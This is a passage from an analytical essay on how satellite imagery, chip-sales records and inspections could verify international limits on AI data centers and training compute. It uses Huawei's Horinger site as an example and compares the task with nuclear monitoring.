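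The top of that interval is about four times the bottom, but this uncertainty doesn't change the main conclusion. Cottier and Bye put Horinger at about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, and the interval corresponds to roughly 3% to 13%. If the true figure were twice the top of the interval, Horinger would still have only about a quarter of Colossus 2's capacity.

Horinger's rank within China is less certain. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites, one belonging to the company VNET and the other to Huawei, probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026), an August article in the state-run Global Times, reported that the energy company Envision had opened the country's largest AI computing park in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia.

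The two rankings may not conflict, because Envision's 2 gigawatts is a planned total and Epoch AI was estimating what is running now. Satellite images could help settle this by showing how much cooling equipment Envision has installed. At 2 gigawatts, the site would need about seven times as much cooling as Horinger's four AI buildings.

No outside group appears to have challenged the Horinger estimate in its first month. Cottier and Bye checked its plausibility against Huawei's total sales and found that the site would have used about 11% of the 910C chips sold by the end of March. They had used the same sales data to make the estimate, so the check isn't independent.

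An official figure allows a rough check of the capacity estimate for Horinger. People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) puts Inner Mongolia's total computing capacity at 363,000 petaflops in August 2026. That equals about 183,000 H100s if the figure refers to 8-bit arithmetic, or 367,000 if it refers to 16-bit. Horinger would then have between about a fifth and a little under half of the region's capacity, which is possible for one of the largest sites in the country.

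Huawei's less efficient chips also make its data centers easier to see. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, compared with about 0.85 at Colossus 2. Huawei therefore has to build about two and a half times as much power and cooling equipment for the same computing capacity.

### Declaring large data centers

If an agreement required governments to declare every AI data center above 10 MW, satellite images could confirm that the declared sites exist and are about the right size. They could also reveal an undeclared site, though analysts would usually need a lead to find it.

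If an agreement required countries to list their AI data centers, leaving one off would be a violation. Analysts would have to show that the unlisted building was an AI data center, but not what it was used for. Nuclear agreements already work this way. In 2003 the IAEA found that Iran had failed to meet its obligations by not reporting nuclear material, regardless of what the material was for.

Monitors would find it much harder to show that a list of data centers was complete. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. Many of them do ordinary computing, so monitors would have to work out which ones belonged on the list. Epoch AI's list is still far from complete.

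Records of chip sales could show that some AI chips were missing. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. They think further work could trace many of the others but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. A million chips could be used to exceed even the loosest proposed limit on training within weeks, so sales records can't yet rule out a serious violation. Electricity records and inspections would have to account for more of the missing chips.

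An independent group that found an undeclared site could only publish its evidence. A government that took the evidence seriously could ask the other side for an explanation. Six of the eight proposals would also allow a "challenge inspection," in which inspectors visit a suspicious site on demand.

### Pausing construction

Satellite images could verify a pause in construction better than any other commitment. Monitors could photograph every known site when the pause began and compare later images with that baseline. New foundations or an extra story would be strong evidence that construction had continued. At Horinger, for example, Epoch AI could tell in August 2026 that workers were putting up Building 6 and had not started Building 3.

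Monitors would also have plenty of time to detect a new building before it was fully operating. Epoch AI found that Huawei's earlier buildings at Horinger took about two years, on average, to go from the start of shell construction to roughly full operation. With one image a month, a monitor would probably notice a new building in the first 5% of that period, or a little later if sellers delayed the images.

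Buildings that are almost finished would be hard to monitor. Building 2 at Horinger was structurally complete by the summer, and Epoch AI allowed three months after the September filing to install servers. If a pause had begun in September, images could not have shown whether Huawei kept installing chips.

The agreement would therefore have to specify whether installing chips counted as construction. If installation counted, monitors would need delivery records or someone inside the building. Vaguer wording would leave the same uncertainty as Iran's "status quo" promise did.

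If a company kept building against its government's wishes, national or local authorities could order it to stop. If the government was behind the work, the other countries in the agreement would have to respond. They could demand a visit or threaten to resume their own construction.

### Capping a site's capacity

Analysts can use satellite images to detect a large violation of a cap on computing capacity, but not a small one. Suppose an agreement capped each site at 100,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger's estimated capacity of 81,000 is under the cap, but the interval goes up to 141,000, so outside analysts could not say with confidence that Huawei had complied. If the cap were 30,000, the same estimate would be strong evidence of a violation.

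A cap in megawatts would be easier to check because analysts wouldn't have to guess which chips a site used. If the cap were 100 MW and analysts estimated a site's power at 150 MW, the site would probably be over the limit. Even if that estimate were 1.4 times the true figure, the true figure would be about 107 MW. But a fixed cap on power would limit computing less each year as chips became more efficient. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap and agree each time on how much chips had improved.

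They would also have to define what counts as one site. Epoch AI generally treats buildings less than 10 km apart as one data center if they have the same operator or hardware owner. Under a narrower definition, a campus could count as several sites, each below the cap.

Electricity meters could show how much power a site was using, and inspectors could count the chips. An independent estimate would mainly help decide where to send the inspectors first. Imposing a penalty based on a satellite image alone would be unwise, given the margins of error.

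### Limiting training runs

Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs that use more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The limit would be 10²⁴ in the strictest proposal and 10²⁷ in the two loosest. The table shows how quickly sites of different sizes could reach these limits, assuming for illustration that their chips ran at 40% of their maximum 8-bit speed.

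| Limit on a training run | Site with 10,000 H100-equivalents | Horinger (81,000) | Colossus 2 (1,112,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 35 hours | 4 hours | 19 minutes |
| 10²⁵ operations | 15 days | 43 hours | 3 hours |
| 10²⁷ operations | 4 years | 6 months | 13 days |

If an agreement limited the training of any single model to 10²⁷ operations, satellite images could help to clear a small site of suspicion, because a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need four years to exceed the limit. With a limit of 10²⁴, images would be almost useless, because any site big enough to recognize could exceed it within a day and a half.

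The table also applies only if each site works alone. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips in different places could together carry out a large training run. The relevant figure would then be a country's total capacity, not the size of its largest site.

Someone would need access to the chips to check how they were being used. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centers keep a register of how they use their chips. Verifiers could rerun some of the declared work on computers that both sides trusted, then check that the chips had too little time left over for a banned training run. Another option is to restrict the flow of data between groups of chips, so that the chips could still run models for users but could not efficiently train a model together. Scher and Thiergart still think that compliance with such a ban would be difficult to verify, and that most of the methods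 they discuss need years of development.

Independent analysts are unlikely to get this kind of access, because the records could reveal valuable code and models. An official inspectorate, or verifiers approved by both sides, would do the work instead. People outside government could still help by reporting violations at their own workplaces, as Rotblat wanted citizens to do for nuclear weapons. Five of the eight proposals include whistleblower protection.

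### How the job compares with nuclear monitoring

AI monitors have many more sites to watch than nuclear analysts do. Much of the public debate about Iran's nuclear program has concerned a handful of places, and analysts have studied some of them for more than 20 years. A group covering hundreds of data centers could not give each one that much attention.

The larger number of sites does have some advantages. Because Huawei reuses its designs, Epoch AI could use a similar building at the company's Wuhu campus to help forecast when Building 6 at Horinger would open. More sites also give analysts more chances to check how accurate their methods are.

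Data centers also change faster than nuclear sites, which mostly makes monitoring harder. Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger doubled between May and August 2026, when one more building started running. Across Inner Mongolia, computing capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years, according to People's Daily Online. At that pace, a list of sites soon goes out of date. But forecasts get tested sooner. Epoch AI should learn within months whether it was right about Building 2, while after six years analysts still don't know what Pickaxe Mountain is for.

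Public records help a great deal in the United States and much less in China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a website that uses Epoch AI's data, covers 86 sites, only three of them Chinese. It attributes this to what open sources can verify rather than to where companies are building.

Trade data may fill part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a database that uses customs and production records to estimate where the world's AI chips are. But estimates of China's total are still very uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses demand for AI services to estimate a total of between 558,000 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Horinger could be anywhere from 3% to 15% of that total. The range is too wide to calculate how much capacity is missing from a list of Chinese sites.

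Monitors' biggest disadvantage is probably that AI chips have civilian uses. A secret enrichment plant is alarming as soon as someone finds it, because a country with a peaceful program has little reason to hide one. A data center is an ordinary business, and its owner may have good commercial reasons to keep the details private. Unless an agreement required owners to declare their data centers, finding an undeclared one would not prove a violation. Many owners do announce their data centers, though, also for commercial reasons.

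Unlike the reactors at Khushab, chips are also easy to move. An owner could replace or remove thousands of them without changing anything visible from above. Nuclear analysts have the same problem with centrifuges, which Iran may have moved into Pickaxe Mountain without their noticing. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart want cameras inside data centers.

Moved chips still need power and cooling, which limits where they can go. Plutonium from the 1990s can still be used in a weapon, but chips become outdated because old ones need far more power than new ones to do the same work. A hidden stock of chips would therefore fall behind, although better algorithms could keep it dangerous for longer.
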